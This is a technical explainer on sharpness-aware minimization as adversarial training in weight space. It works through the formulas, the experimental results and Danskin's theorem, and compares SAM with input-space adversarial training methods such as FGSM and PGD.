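# Sharpness-aware minimization as adversarial training in weight space

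## Worst-case training over inputs and over weights

Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimization both train a neural network against a worst case. Adversarial training (AT) alters each training input, within a set limit, to raise the model's error as much as possible, then fits the model to the altered inputs. Researchers developed it to protect classifiers from tampered images. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) perturbs the model's weights instead. Each training step finds nearby weights where the error is higher, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) proposed SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* to improve accuracy on new data, rather than to defend against attacks.

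Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimization have nearly identical formulas, except that the first perturbs the inputs and the second perturbs the weights. The mathematics partly justifies expecting a model trained to tolerate changes in its weights to tolerate adversarial inputs too. A single layer of a network is enough to show both the basis for this inference and the gaps in it.

### Losses, gradients and norms

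A network computes its output from an input x and a list of adjustable numbers, the weights w. The loss L(w; x, y) measures how far the output is from the correct answer y, and training lowers the average loss over many examples. For example, a model with two weights might output w·x (each weight times its input, summed) and have the loss ½(w·x − y)². If w = (3, −4), x = (1, 1) and y = 0, the output is −1 and the loss is ½.

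The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each number that can change, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. This example has two gradients because the weights and inputs can both change. The weight gradient is (w·x − y)x = (−1, −1) and the input gradient is (w·x − y)w = (−3, 4). Both contain the factor w·x − y. Ordinary training steps against the weight gradient, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes that gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step.

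The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, measures curvature. For the two weights above, every entry of the Hessian is 1, and its eigenvalues (the curvatures along its principal directions) are 2 and 0. The loss curves upward when both weights rise together and does not change when one rises by as much as the other falls.

A norm measures the size of a vector. The vector (3, −4) has Euclidean norm 5, max norm 4 and L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) 7. A norm ball of radius ε contains every perturbation of norm at most ε. In a max-norm ball, each pixel of an image may change by up to ε. A Euclidean ball limits the combined size of the changes, so an adversary could concentrate them in a few pixels.

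For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about g·δ, where g is the gradient. The largest value of g·δ over a ball of radius ε is ε times the dual norm of g. For the max-norm ball, the worst δ moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, so the dual norm is the L1 norm, and for g = (−3, 4) the rise is 7ε. For the same g, the worst δ in the Euclidean ball points along g, and the rise is 5ε because the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

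### Training on the worst inputs

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the max-norm case to explain why tiny changes fool classifiers. In a linear model, w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ, so δ = ε sign(w) shifts the output by ε times the L1 norm of w. Each pixel changes by only ε, but the shift in the output grows with the number of pixels. A 32 by 32 colour image holds 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 1/255, one step of an 8-bit pixel, can shift the output by about 12 times the average absolute weight.

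For networks that are not linear, Goodfellow and colleagues took the sign of the loss gradient instead:

x + ε sign(∇ₓL)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It gives the exact worst case for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. One such model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, had 1.6% error on the original images and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On a deep network, FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, but it was still effective. One type of network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on such examples. Training with random noise of ±ε on each pixel only lowered the error to 86.2%, because a random direction has on average no component along the gradient.

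Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this kind of training into a general form whose roots in robust optimization they traced to the statistician Abraham Wald. For n training examples it reads:

min over w of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. If the loss stays small at the true inner maximum, no permitted perturbation fools the model on that example. This guarantee depends on finding the maximum, which nobody can do exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small FGSM-like steps and moves the input back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside. Starting from 100,000 random points around single images, they found many separate maxima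 with very similar loss values. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the true maximum, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist. Training then updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed inputs. Danskin's theorem on the derivative of a maximum supports this step when the maximizer is exact.

The usual score for the result is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. A weak attack inflates this score. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the standard cross-entropy loss. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and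 Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Tested on more than 50 published models, it cut the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. Robust accuracy measured with PGD alone is therefore somewhat suspect, and AutoAttack has become the common minimum test.

### Flat minima and the worst weights

The weight-space problem has a different origin. In the mid-1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* that a sharp minimum of the loss requires precise weights, while a flat one allows rough values, takes fewer bits to describe and so should generalize better. Their algorithm looked for the largest box of weight settings within which the training error stayed tolerable. In ten runs on a noisy classification task, it reduced the excess over the lowest achievable error from 1.0–1.4 percentage points to at most 0.25. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues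 (2016) revived the idea in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* to explain why large-batch training gives worse test accuracy. They measured sharpness by searching a small box around the trained weights for the highest loss, in effect using an attack on the weights as a diagnostic. A deep convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had a sharpness of about 925 and a test accuracy of 87.3% after large-batch training, compared with 9 and 89.2% after small-batch training. In preliminary tests, adversarial training on the inputs narrowed the accuracy gap but still led to relatively sharp minima. Objections followed in 2017. *Train longer, generalize better* offered longer training as a way to close the large-batch gap, and other researchers pointed out that rescaling a network's layers can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's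 predictions. The idea later gained support from *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), which compared more than 40 candidate predictors of generalization across more than 10,000 networks. Foret and colleagues cite the strong performance of a sharpness-based measure in that study as a reason to penalize sharpness directly.

Moving Keskar's maximization from diagnosis into training gives the SAM objective:

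min over w of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(w + v; xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Foret and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the weights. The maximum loss, max L(w + v), equals the ordinary loss L(w) plus the rise max L(w + v) − L(w), which is the worst-case measure of sharpness. In practice, SAM replaces the maximization with a single gradient step.

Work since 2020 has weakened the case that flatness explains good test accuracy. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found settings with two-layer networks in which some of the flattest models generalize badly, but sharpness-minimizing algorithms still find good ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compared solutions on the loss surface of a small dataset. Solutions trained on more data tended to be sharp on that surface, and in the paper's high-dimensional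 problems, none of the flat minima performed as well. If both findings are right, SAM can still improve test accuracy, but low sharpness cannot be the whole reason.

### One perturbation per example, or one for all

The AT objective averages the maximum loss of each example, so each example gets its own input perturbation δᵢ, whereas SAM maximizes the average loss, so all examples share one weight perturbation v. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which introduced a method for perturbing inputs and weights together, describes the input perturbation as a "local" worst case and the weight perturbation as a "global" one.

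Two examples with weight gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0) show the difference. Separate perturbations of size ρ can raise each loss by about ρ. A shared perturbation that raises one loss lowers the other, so the average does not change to first order. Near a minimum of the training loss, the individual gradients normally nearly cancel in this way, and a shared perturbation can raise the average loss mainly through curvature. Separate perturbations can still raise each example's loss along its own gradient.

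In practice, SAM falls between using one perturbation for the whole training set and using one per example. Foret and colleagues split each batch across several processors and let each compute its own v, so that m examples share a perturbation. They called the corresponding quantity m-sharpness. In their tests with a small network on CIFAR-10, smaller groups tended to give lower test error, and m-sharpness also tracked the gap between training and test performance better as m shrank. At m = 1 the average moves outside the maximum, exactly as in AT. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, write both objectives with the average outside, which makes them look symmetric. Some of that symmetry comes from choosing m = 1, since the objective over the whole training set lacks it.

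The two adversaries also serve different purposes. The input adversary represents a person who can alter an image, and ε has a practical meaning, such as a change too small for an 8-bit pixel to record. If the attack used in training misses the worst input, a real attacker may find it. SAM's weight adversary usually doesn't represent a real attacker. Users tune its radius ρ for test accuracy, and a crude inner maximization does no harm if the test error falls. An attacker with access to a computer's memory can flip stored bits of a model's weights, but SAM was not designed to defend against that attack.

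### A linear layer under both perturbations

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Adding δ to the input changes the output to W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ. Adding v to the weights, where v is now a matrix, changes the output to (W + v)x = Wx + vx. In both cases the later layers receive Wx plus a disturbance, and the same disturbance has the same effect on them whatever its source. Zhang and colleagues base their intuitive argument for a link between sharpness-aware minimization and adversarial training on this comparison.

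For a single example x, any input attack δ can be converted into an attack on the first-layer weights W. The weight change v = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² gives vx = Wδ, so it changes the first layer's output exactly as δ does. The Euclidean norm of all the entries of v is at most ‖W‖‖δ‖/‖x‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. So if the loss on x stays low under every first-layer weight change of size up to ρ, it also stays low under every input change of size up to ρ‖x‖/‖W‖.

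This guarantee is narrow, because the protected radius shrinks towards zero when the first-layer weights are large or the input is small. The converted v also acts on every other example and may lower the loss there, so a low *average* loss under weight changes does not protect each example separately. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, give the condition under which the two kinds of perturbation coincide across a whole dataset. The input changes must all come from one matrix A, with δᵢ = Axᵢ, so that W(x + Ax) = (W + WA)x. AT does not restrict input changes in this way. Converting weight changes into input changes can also fail, because vx can point anywhere in the layer's output space, while Wδ must lie in the column space of W.

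Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, work out the same link for gradients. Let f be the network's output and W₁ its first-layer matrix. The gradients of f with respect to W₁ and x share a factor, just as both gradients in the two-weight example contained w·x − y, and it follows that

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇f with respect to W₁‖

For a model that fits its training data exactly under squared loss, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues equals the average squared gradient of the model's output f with respect to the weights. This measure of sharpness, multiplied by ‖W₁‖²/min‖xᵢ‖², is therefore an upper bound on the average squared input gradient at the training points. Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network and a larger convolutional network using SGD with different learning rates and batch sizes, and found a strong correlation between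 the two kinds of gradient across the resulting solutions.

The factor in front is easy to overlook. Multiplying the first layer of a network with ReLU units (which pass positive values and zero out negative ones) by 10 and dividing the next layer by 10 leaves the network's function and its vulnerability to input attacks unchanged, but makes its first-layer weight gradient ten times smaller. That gradient alone would wrongly suggest that the network had become more robust. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) removes such rescalings before measuring flatness and proves a similar bound on input gradients. The bound still depends on the size of the first layer, the length of the shortest training input, and a constant that relates the new measure to the first layer.

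A small input gradient does not guarantee robust accuracy, because the gradient describes only infinitesimal changes, while an attacker can search a whole ball around the input. Cross-entropy gradients can also be small simply because the classifier is confident. As its confidence in the right answer approaches 100%, the loss gradients with respect to inputs and weights both shrink towards zero, so the model looks flat in both spaces. Croce and Hein ran PGD on a published CIFAR-10 model whose input gradients were zero in almost every coordinate, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the attack work and lowered the measured robustness.

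## The sharpness-aware minimization algorithm of 2020

Foret and colleagues used a linear approximation of the loss to replace SAM's inner maximization with a formula that takes a single gradient step.

### From the objective to the update

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current weights w. For a small perturbation v,

L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + g·v

The worst v therefore solves the dual-norm problem. In a max-norm ball it would be ρ sign(g), the counterpart of FGSM for weights. Foret and colleagues mainly used the Euclidean ball, which gives

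v = ρ g/‖g‖

Training then has to lower L(w + v) by changing w. Because g changes with w, so does v, and the chain rule gives two terms: the gradient of the loss at w + v, and a correction that involves the Hessian. Foret and colleagues dropped the correction to save computation (in a small test, keeping it made the test error worse). The update that remains is

w ← w − η ∇L(w + ρ g/‖g‖)

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

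Each SAM step draws a batch of examples, computes g on it, moves the weights to w + v, computes a second gradient there on the same batch, then moves the weights back to w and updates them with the second gradient. Each gradient takes a backward pass through the network, so a SAM step takes about twice as much computation as an SGD step. Adversarial training with FGSM also needs two backward passes per step, one to perturb the inputs and another to update the weights.

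### A worked step

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the loss is ½(10a² + b²). The loss surface is a bowl that curves ten times as sharply along a as along b. At (a, b) = (0.1, 1), the gradient (10a, b) is (1, 1), so an ordinary gradient descent step changes both weights by the same amount.

With ρ = 0.1, the SAM perturbation is 0.1 × (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.071, 0.071). The gradient at the perturbed point (0.171, 1.071) is about (1.71, 1.07). The perturbation adds 0.71 to the slope along a but only 0.07 to the slope along b, because the added slope is proportional to the curvature. If η = 0.05, an ordinary step leads to (0.05, 0.95), while a SAM step leads to about (0.015, 0.946), moving farther along a, the direction of higher curvature.

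The linear approximation works well here. The loss rises from 0.55 at the starting point to 0.719 at the perturbed point. The maximum within the ball is 0.725, so a perturbation computed from a single gradient achieves 96% of the possible increase.

This bowl has only one minimum, so SAM can change only the path training takes to it. A large network can fit the training data with many different settings of its weights, and a persistent push against steep directions can change which of them training reaches. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Influence of Overparameterization on Sharpness-aware Minimization*, argue that SAM's success depends on the existence of solutions that differ in flatness, which networks with far more weights than they need usually have.

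### The bound behind the objective

Foret and colleagues motivated the objective with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem about models with random weights. The bound limits a model's average test loss by its average training loss plus a complexity term, which measures how far the distribution of the weights is from a distribution chosen before anyone saw the data.

"Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization" applies the theorem to an ordinary network by adding Gaussian noise to each of its k weights. With high probability over the choice of n training examples, the average test loss of the noisy network is at most its average training loss plus a term that grows with k and the size of the weights and shrinks with n. The paper then sets the noise level so that the noise vector almost always has length at most ρ. Noise of that length cannot raise the training loss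 above its maximum within distance ρ of the original weights, so this maximum can replace the average training loss in the bound, apart from a small remainder.

The theorem still concerns the test loss of the noisy network. To get back to the network without noise, Foret and colleagues assume that adding Gaussian noise to the weights does not lower the test loss. They expect this to hold for a trained network but not for arbitrary weights. The result is

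test loss at w ≤ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

where L is the training loss and h is an increasing function. Since the exact form of h depends on details of the proof, they replaced it with an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖², which gives the SAM objective.

The assumption is plausible, but the bound is far too loose to predict an error rate, so it is at best a reason to try the objective. An error rate cannot exceed 1, but according to a calculation in the proof, h exceeds 1 whenever ‖w‖² is greater than ρ²(exp(4n/k) − 1). For example, Foret and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10, which has about 36.5 million weights, on 50,000 images with ρ as high as 0.1. At those values, h exceeds 1 if the weight vector is longer than about 0.007, and the weight vector of any trained network of that size is far longer.

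### Accuracy gains in 2020 and since

The case for SAM was therefore mostly empirical. Foret and colleagues took existing training recipes and replaced only the optimizer. On the CIFAR datasets, they used held-out training images to choose ρ from six values between 0.01 and 0.5, and averaged results over five runs. Because SAM doubles the computation per step, they trained the models without SAM for both the standard number of epochs (passes through the training data) and twice that number, and reported the better score.

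Sharpness-aware minimization reduced WideResNet-28-10's error from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Networks that already used heavy regularization improved less. The best of them went from 10.6% to 10.3% on CIFAR-100, a record at the time for training without extra data.

On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Foret and colleagues trained residual networks of different depths and obtained these error rates:

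| Epochs | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, SAM | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.9% | 22.5% | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| 200 | 22.3% | 21.4% | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| 400 | 22.3% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 18.4% |

At equal compute, the standard result to compare with each SAM result is one row down. SAM still clearly lowers the deeper network's error, from 20.3% to 19.2% and from 20.9% to 18.5%. For ResNet-50, 100 epochs of SAM are slightly worse than 200 epochs of standard training, and SAM does better only in longer runs.

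SAM also helped when training labels were wrong. After Foret and colleagues randomly changed labels in CIFAR-10 at a noise rate of 80%, a small network reached 26.2% test accuracy with SGD and 77.9% with SAM.

To check whether SAM lowers curvature, Foret et al. estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the largest eigenvalue was about 24 with SGD and 1.0 with SAM. This is good evidence that SAM reaches flatter solutions by that measure, but it does not establish that flatness caused the accuracy gains.

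Newer image classifiers have passed these records from 2020, but later experiments have also found that SAM improves on SGD. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 with a newer recipe and measured 81.7% accuracy with SGD and 84.9% with SAM. ResNet-50 on ImageNet reached 76.6% with SGD and 77.1% with SAM. When they fine-tuned a model on only 1,020 flower photographs, SAM did slightly worse than the standard optimizer.

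Much of the research on SAM in 2025–26 aims to reduce its computation and its sensitivity to ρ. *Temperon* (2026) is about matching SAM's quality in a third less running time, and *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) proposes adapting ρ to the local sharpness during training. Other work extends SAM beyond image classifiers. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the idea to language models, which can lose earlier abilities when developers train them further.

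Some of SAM's extra computation may be avoidable, because SAM matters most near the end of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, switched between SAM and ordinary training at different points. On CIFAR-100, models that started with SAM but dropped it within the first 70% of epochs did no better than models that never used it, while turning SAM on late improved results significantly. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024) reports that using SAM for only the last few epochs generalizes about as well as using it throughout.

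### Smaller groups generalize better

The CIFAR gains come from a version of SAM that differs from the objective in the generalization bound. The bound concerns one perturbation for the whole training set, but the experiments split each batch of 256 images among eight processors and used a separate perturbation for each group of 32. Models generalize better when fewer images share a perturbation (the m-sharpness finding), which implies that this move towards adversarial training helped.

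Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested how much it matters that SAM computes perturbations on small groups of examples instead of the full training set. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in four ways: without perturbations, with random weight perturbations, with SAM in groups of 128, and with an approximation of SAM over the full training set. Only SAM in groups of 128 substantially reduced test error. In further tests with batches of 256, the error kept falling with smaller groups.

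Their full-set version has a weakness. Computing the gradient over all the training data at each step would take a great deal of computation, so they took the perturbation from one random batch and the update from another. This matches full-set SAM on average, but a single batch gives a noisy estimate of the full gradient, and much of each perturbation may have pointed in directions irrelevant to the examples in the update. Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test with the actual full gradient and reached the same conclusion. Perturbing along it did not improve on the base optimizer and did worse on several datasets.

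Small groups might help because a single gradient step finds the worst perturbation more accurately when fewer examples share it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found some support for the premise. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 model and groups of 1,024 examples, a 100-step search found up to ten times as much sharpness as one step. But training with a more accurate search did not noticeably improve test error, so search accuracy is probably not why small groups help.

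They also suspected that batch normalization contributed to the benefit of small groups. This common type of layer rescales its inputs using statistics of the current batch, so it works differently when the batch is split. But networks with group normalization, which does not depend on the batch, also benefited from small groups.

Their own explanation is that small groups change which of the many possible solutions training reaches. They proved a version of this for diagonal linear networks, a simplified model that makes linear predictions but builds each coefficient from squared weights. The task was to recover a rule that uses only a few of many input features. Any solution that fits all the data exactly is also optimal for SAM, whatever the group size, because every example's gradient is zero there and so is the perturbation. These solutions therefore tie on the SAM objective, and which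 one training reaches depends on the path it takes.

In such networks, starting from smaller weights produces solutions that use fewer features, which suits this task. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that SAM acts like shrinking the starting weights. To first order in ρ, this shrinking is typically about n times stronger in the exponent when each of the n examples has its own perturbation than when all share one. In a simulation, per-example SAM had a much lower test loss than ordinary training, while full-set SAM had about the same loss. The proof does not carry over to deep networks, but it shows one way that group size alone can matter.

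### Which part of the gradient helps

To find the source of SAM's benefit within the perturbation, Li and colleagues split each batch's gradient into two perpendicular parts. One lies along the full gradient, and the remainder, which they call stochastic gradient noise, is specific to the batch. Using only the full-gradient part did not help in their test above, but using only the batch-specific part worked better than standard SAM.

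They also computed the perturbation on a larger batch that contained the one used for the update. As the larger batch grew from 128 to 1,280 images, the perturbation moved closer to the direction of the full gradient, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell. When they instead used an unrelated batch of the same size, most of SAM's advantage over SGD disappeared. So the perturbation has to raise the loss on the particular examples that the model then learns from, rather than just add noise.

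Their method, Friendly SAM, subtracts an estimate of the full gradient from the batch gradient g before computing the perturbation:

v = ρ (g − ḡ)/‖g − ḡ‖

Here ḡ is a running average of the gradients from recent batches, so the method needs no extra backward pass. In ordinary conditions, Friendly SAM beats SAM by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.2 to 0.4 on CIFAR-100, and 0.2 on ImageNet. The gain is larger where SAM is fragile. When Li and colleagues doubled ρ from its best value on CIFAR-100, SAM's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.8%, but Friendly SAM still reached 80.3%. With 80% label noise on CIFAR-10, SAM's accuracy fell to 31.7% in their setup, while Friendly SAM reached 59.4%.

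Friendly SAM is named for its effect on the rest of the data. It looks for weights that raise the loss on the current batch while changing the loss on other examples as little as possible. Adversarial training has this property automatically, because changing one image does not affect the loss on another. Weight perturbations always affect every example, but using small groups and subtracting ḡ both reduce this side effect.

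Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, turned these observations into a formula. They analysed a simpler version of SAM that uses v = ρg, without dividing by the gradient's length. (Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that this version performs about as well: 4.15% error on CIFAR-10 compared with 3.94%, and nearly identical results on CIFAR-100.) On average, and for small ρ and η, training with groups of m examples behaves as if the loss had an extra penalty:

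(ρ/2)‖g‖² + (ρ/2m) tr(V)

In this formula g is the full gradient, and tr(V) is the average squared distance between a single example's gradient and g. For the earlier pair of examples with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), g is zero and tr(V) is 1. The penalty on this pair is ρ/2 with per-example SAM and zero with full-gradient SAM. Late in training, when the full gradient is close to zero, the variance term dominates and its weight grows as m shrinks. This fits the finding that using SAM only late in training is enough.

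*VASSO* (2025) objects that m-sharpness is unlikely to hold universally and is not simply a matter of gradient variance. Its evidence includes the experiment with an unrelated batch, in which the perturbation has the same variance as in standard SAM but gives worse accuracy. This shows that noisier perturbations are not better in themselves. The result is still consistent with the formula, because the variance term arises only when the same examples supply both the perturbation and the update. If the two batches are independent, the noise in the perturbation averages out to first order and only the penalty on ‖g‖² remains, as in full-set SAM.

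Very small groups are still impractical on a single processor because it has to compute their perturbations one after another. With many processors, computing a separate perturbation on each one reduces communication, because they don't have to exchange gradients before perturbing the weights. Luo and colleagues also tried to get the benefit without small groups by giving examples with noisier gradients more influence on the perturbation.

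### The worst case that matters

These findings undermine the original justification for SAM. As Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out, the PAC-Bayes proof starts with random noise and then replaces it with the worst perturbation, which can only loosen the bound. Giving each group its own worst perturbation loosens it again, because the average of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the average. Judged by the bound, random noise should be best and small-group SAM worst, but in their experiments small-group SAM was the only one of the three that clearly worked.

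Lower sharpness does not always mean better generalization. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared models that fit the training data perfectly, measuring sharpness over groups of 128 examples. A model trained with SAM on batches of 1,024 was flatter than one trained without SAM on batches of 128, but it had higher test error (6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10, and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100). Among models trained with the same batch size, the flatter SAM models did generalize better.

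SAM still seems to need a worst-case perturbation, but over fewer examples. *How Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimizes Sharpness?* shows theoretically that, for small ρ and η, full-batch SAM reduces sharpness in the worst direction, whereas SAM with a batch size of 1 reduces sharpness averaged over all directions. The earlier two-weight model w·x illustrates how perturbing the weights separately for each example can reduce average sharpness. Its squared loss on one example curves in only one direction, and that example's gradient points along it, so per-example SAM perturbs the weights in the direction where that example is sensitive. Across many examples, these perturbations cover all the curved directions of the training loss.

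Random noise also measures average sharpness, but very weakly. A random perturbation of length ρ spreads over all k weights, so curvature raises the loss on average by ρ²/(2k) times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. An adversary that targets the one curved direction of a single example avoids the division by k, which is in the millions for these networks. This probably explains why random perturbations help so little, even though the PAC-Bayes proof is about random noise.

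Even per-example SAM and adversarial training can reward different solutions. Take a linear classifier with labels y = ±1 and a loss ℓ that falls as the margin y(w·x) grows. Under Euclidean limits, the worst-case losses on one example are

adversarial training: ℓ(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖)

per-example SAM: ℓ(y(w·x) − ρ‖x‖)

Adversarial training subtracts an amount from a linear model's margin that depends on the weights, so the model can reduce that amount by fitting the data with smaller weights. The amount SAM subtracts depends only on the input, which training cannot change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use the SAM formula to show that per-example sharpness cannot distinguish between the best-fitting solutions of a linear model. Adversarial training, however, favors the classifier with smaller weights when two have equal margins.

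## The derivative that the sharpness-aware step leaves out

Foret and colleagues dropped a Hessian correction from SAM's update that accounts for how the perturbation v changes with the weights. Adversarial training likewise ignores how the attack on an input would change with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring this change when the perturbation is an exact worst case, but SAM's single gradient step usually doesn't find one.

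### Danskin's theorem

Suppose a loss F(w, δ) depends on weights w and a perturbation δ from a set S, and let φ(w) be its maximum over S. The theorem requires S to be compact (closed and bounded, like a norm ball) and F to have a gradient in w, ∇F(w, δ), that varies continuously with both w and δ. The slope of φ in any direction h is then

φ′(w; h) = max over δ* of h·∇F(w, δ*)

where δ* ranges over all the perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, φ has an ordinary gradient, ∇φ(w) = ∇F(w, δ*). A small change in w also moves the maximizer, but moving δ a little within S cannot raise the loss to first order, so this movement drops out.

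In adversarial training F is L(w; x + δ, y), so the weight gradient at the worst altered input is the gradient of the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues used this to justify training on PGD examples, and acknowledged two gaps. ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some weights, though training should almost never land exactly on them. PGD also finds local maxima rather than the global one. They argued that the theorem still applies to a smaller set of perturbations in which the local maximum is the highest point, so the update reduces the worst-case loss over that set, though it may not reduce the loss at a worse perturbation outside it.

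Other papers are stricter about the second gap. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to an approximate maximizer, although training seems to work in practice against the type of perturbation it uses. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for non-smooth losses and shows how a poor inner solution can stall training, because the gradient there may be zero when the gradient at the true maximizer is not. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on PGD examples fell consistently during training on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so the approximation was good enough there.

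### When several perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues also argued in a corollary that, even when the maximizer is not unique, a step against the gradient at any maximizer lowers φ unless that gradient is zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false, and that such a step can raise the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

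The proof errs by setting h = +∇F(w, δ*) in the slope formula, which shows only that φ rises along the gradient. If there is one maximizer, φ must then fall in the opposite direction, but with several it can rise both ways, as |x| does on either side of zero. Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, uses this case in the slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, with F(x, δ) = xδ and δ between −1 and 1. The maximum over δ is |x|, and at x = 0 every δ attains it. Choosing δ = 1 there gives a gradient of 1, but any step towards negative x, however short, makes |x| larger.

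That example starts at the minimum, where no step could have lowered the worst-case loss. Elsewhere, when two attacks tie, following the gradient of one can raise the worst-case loss even though another step would lower it. Suppose two attacks on an image give the same highest loss, with weight gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1). A small step against the first gradient, along (−3, −1), lowers the first loss but raises the second, so the worst-case loss rises. A small step along (0, −1) lowers both.

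Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), finds this second step. It collects several maximizers, considers every weighted average of their gradients (with non-negative weights that add up to 1), and steps against the shortest. Here that is (0, 1), halfway between the two gradients. The shortest average p has an inner product of at least ‖p‖² with every gradient in the collection, so a small step against it lowers all the tied losses. If p is zero, no direction lowers them all. For losses that are convex in w, the set of these averages is the set of all subgradients of φ (the generalized slopes of a function with kinks), by the version of Danskin's theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

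Exact ties are probably rare in a deep network, but near ties may be common. Mądry and colleagues found similar losses at separate maxima, which is reassuring about PGD as an attack but less so for training. When two maxima nearly tie, descending the gradient at the higher one lowers the worst-case loss only until the other becomes higher, and a normal training step may go well past that point.

The practical harm is less clear. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and that training was more stable. But PGD still did better on networks with the usual combination of ReLU units and batch normalization, and they had no theoretical explanation for that.

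*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) later found that much of a DDi text classifier's apparent robustness came from its extremely confident outputs. The model, trained on film reviews, had 61.1% robust accuracy under an attack that swaps words for synonyms, compared with 20.4% after ordinary training, but only 23.1% once the attacker rescaled its outputs. The overconfidence came from DDi's scaling of every gradient to length one, not from its choice of direction, and the same scaling made ordinary training produce overconfident models too. With seven PGD steps per attack instead of three, robust accuracy after rescaling was 31.2%, so DDi may still have brought some real gain.

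### The theorem applied to weights

For SAM's objective, the function to maximize is L(w + v), and S is the ball ‖v‖ ≤ ρ. If the worst perturbation v* is unique, Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of the maximum as ∇L(w + v*). This gradient is exact even though it ignores how v* depends on w.

A direct calculation shows why, assuming that v* varies smoothly with w. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of v* with respect to w. By the chain rule, the gradient of the maximum is

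∇L(w + v*) + Jᵀ∇L(w + v*)

Suppose v* lies on the surface of the ball. Its length is then ρ for all nearby w, and differentiating v*·v* = ρ² gives Jᵀv* = 0. The gradient at w + v* must point along v*, because otherwise sliding v* around the surface would raise the loss further. So ∇L(w + v*) = λv* for some number λ, and the second term is λJᵀv* = 0. If v* lies inside the ball, the gradient at w + v* is zero, so the second term is zero too.

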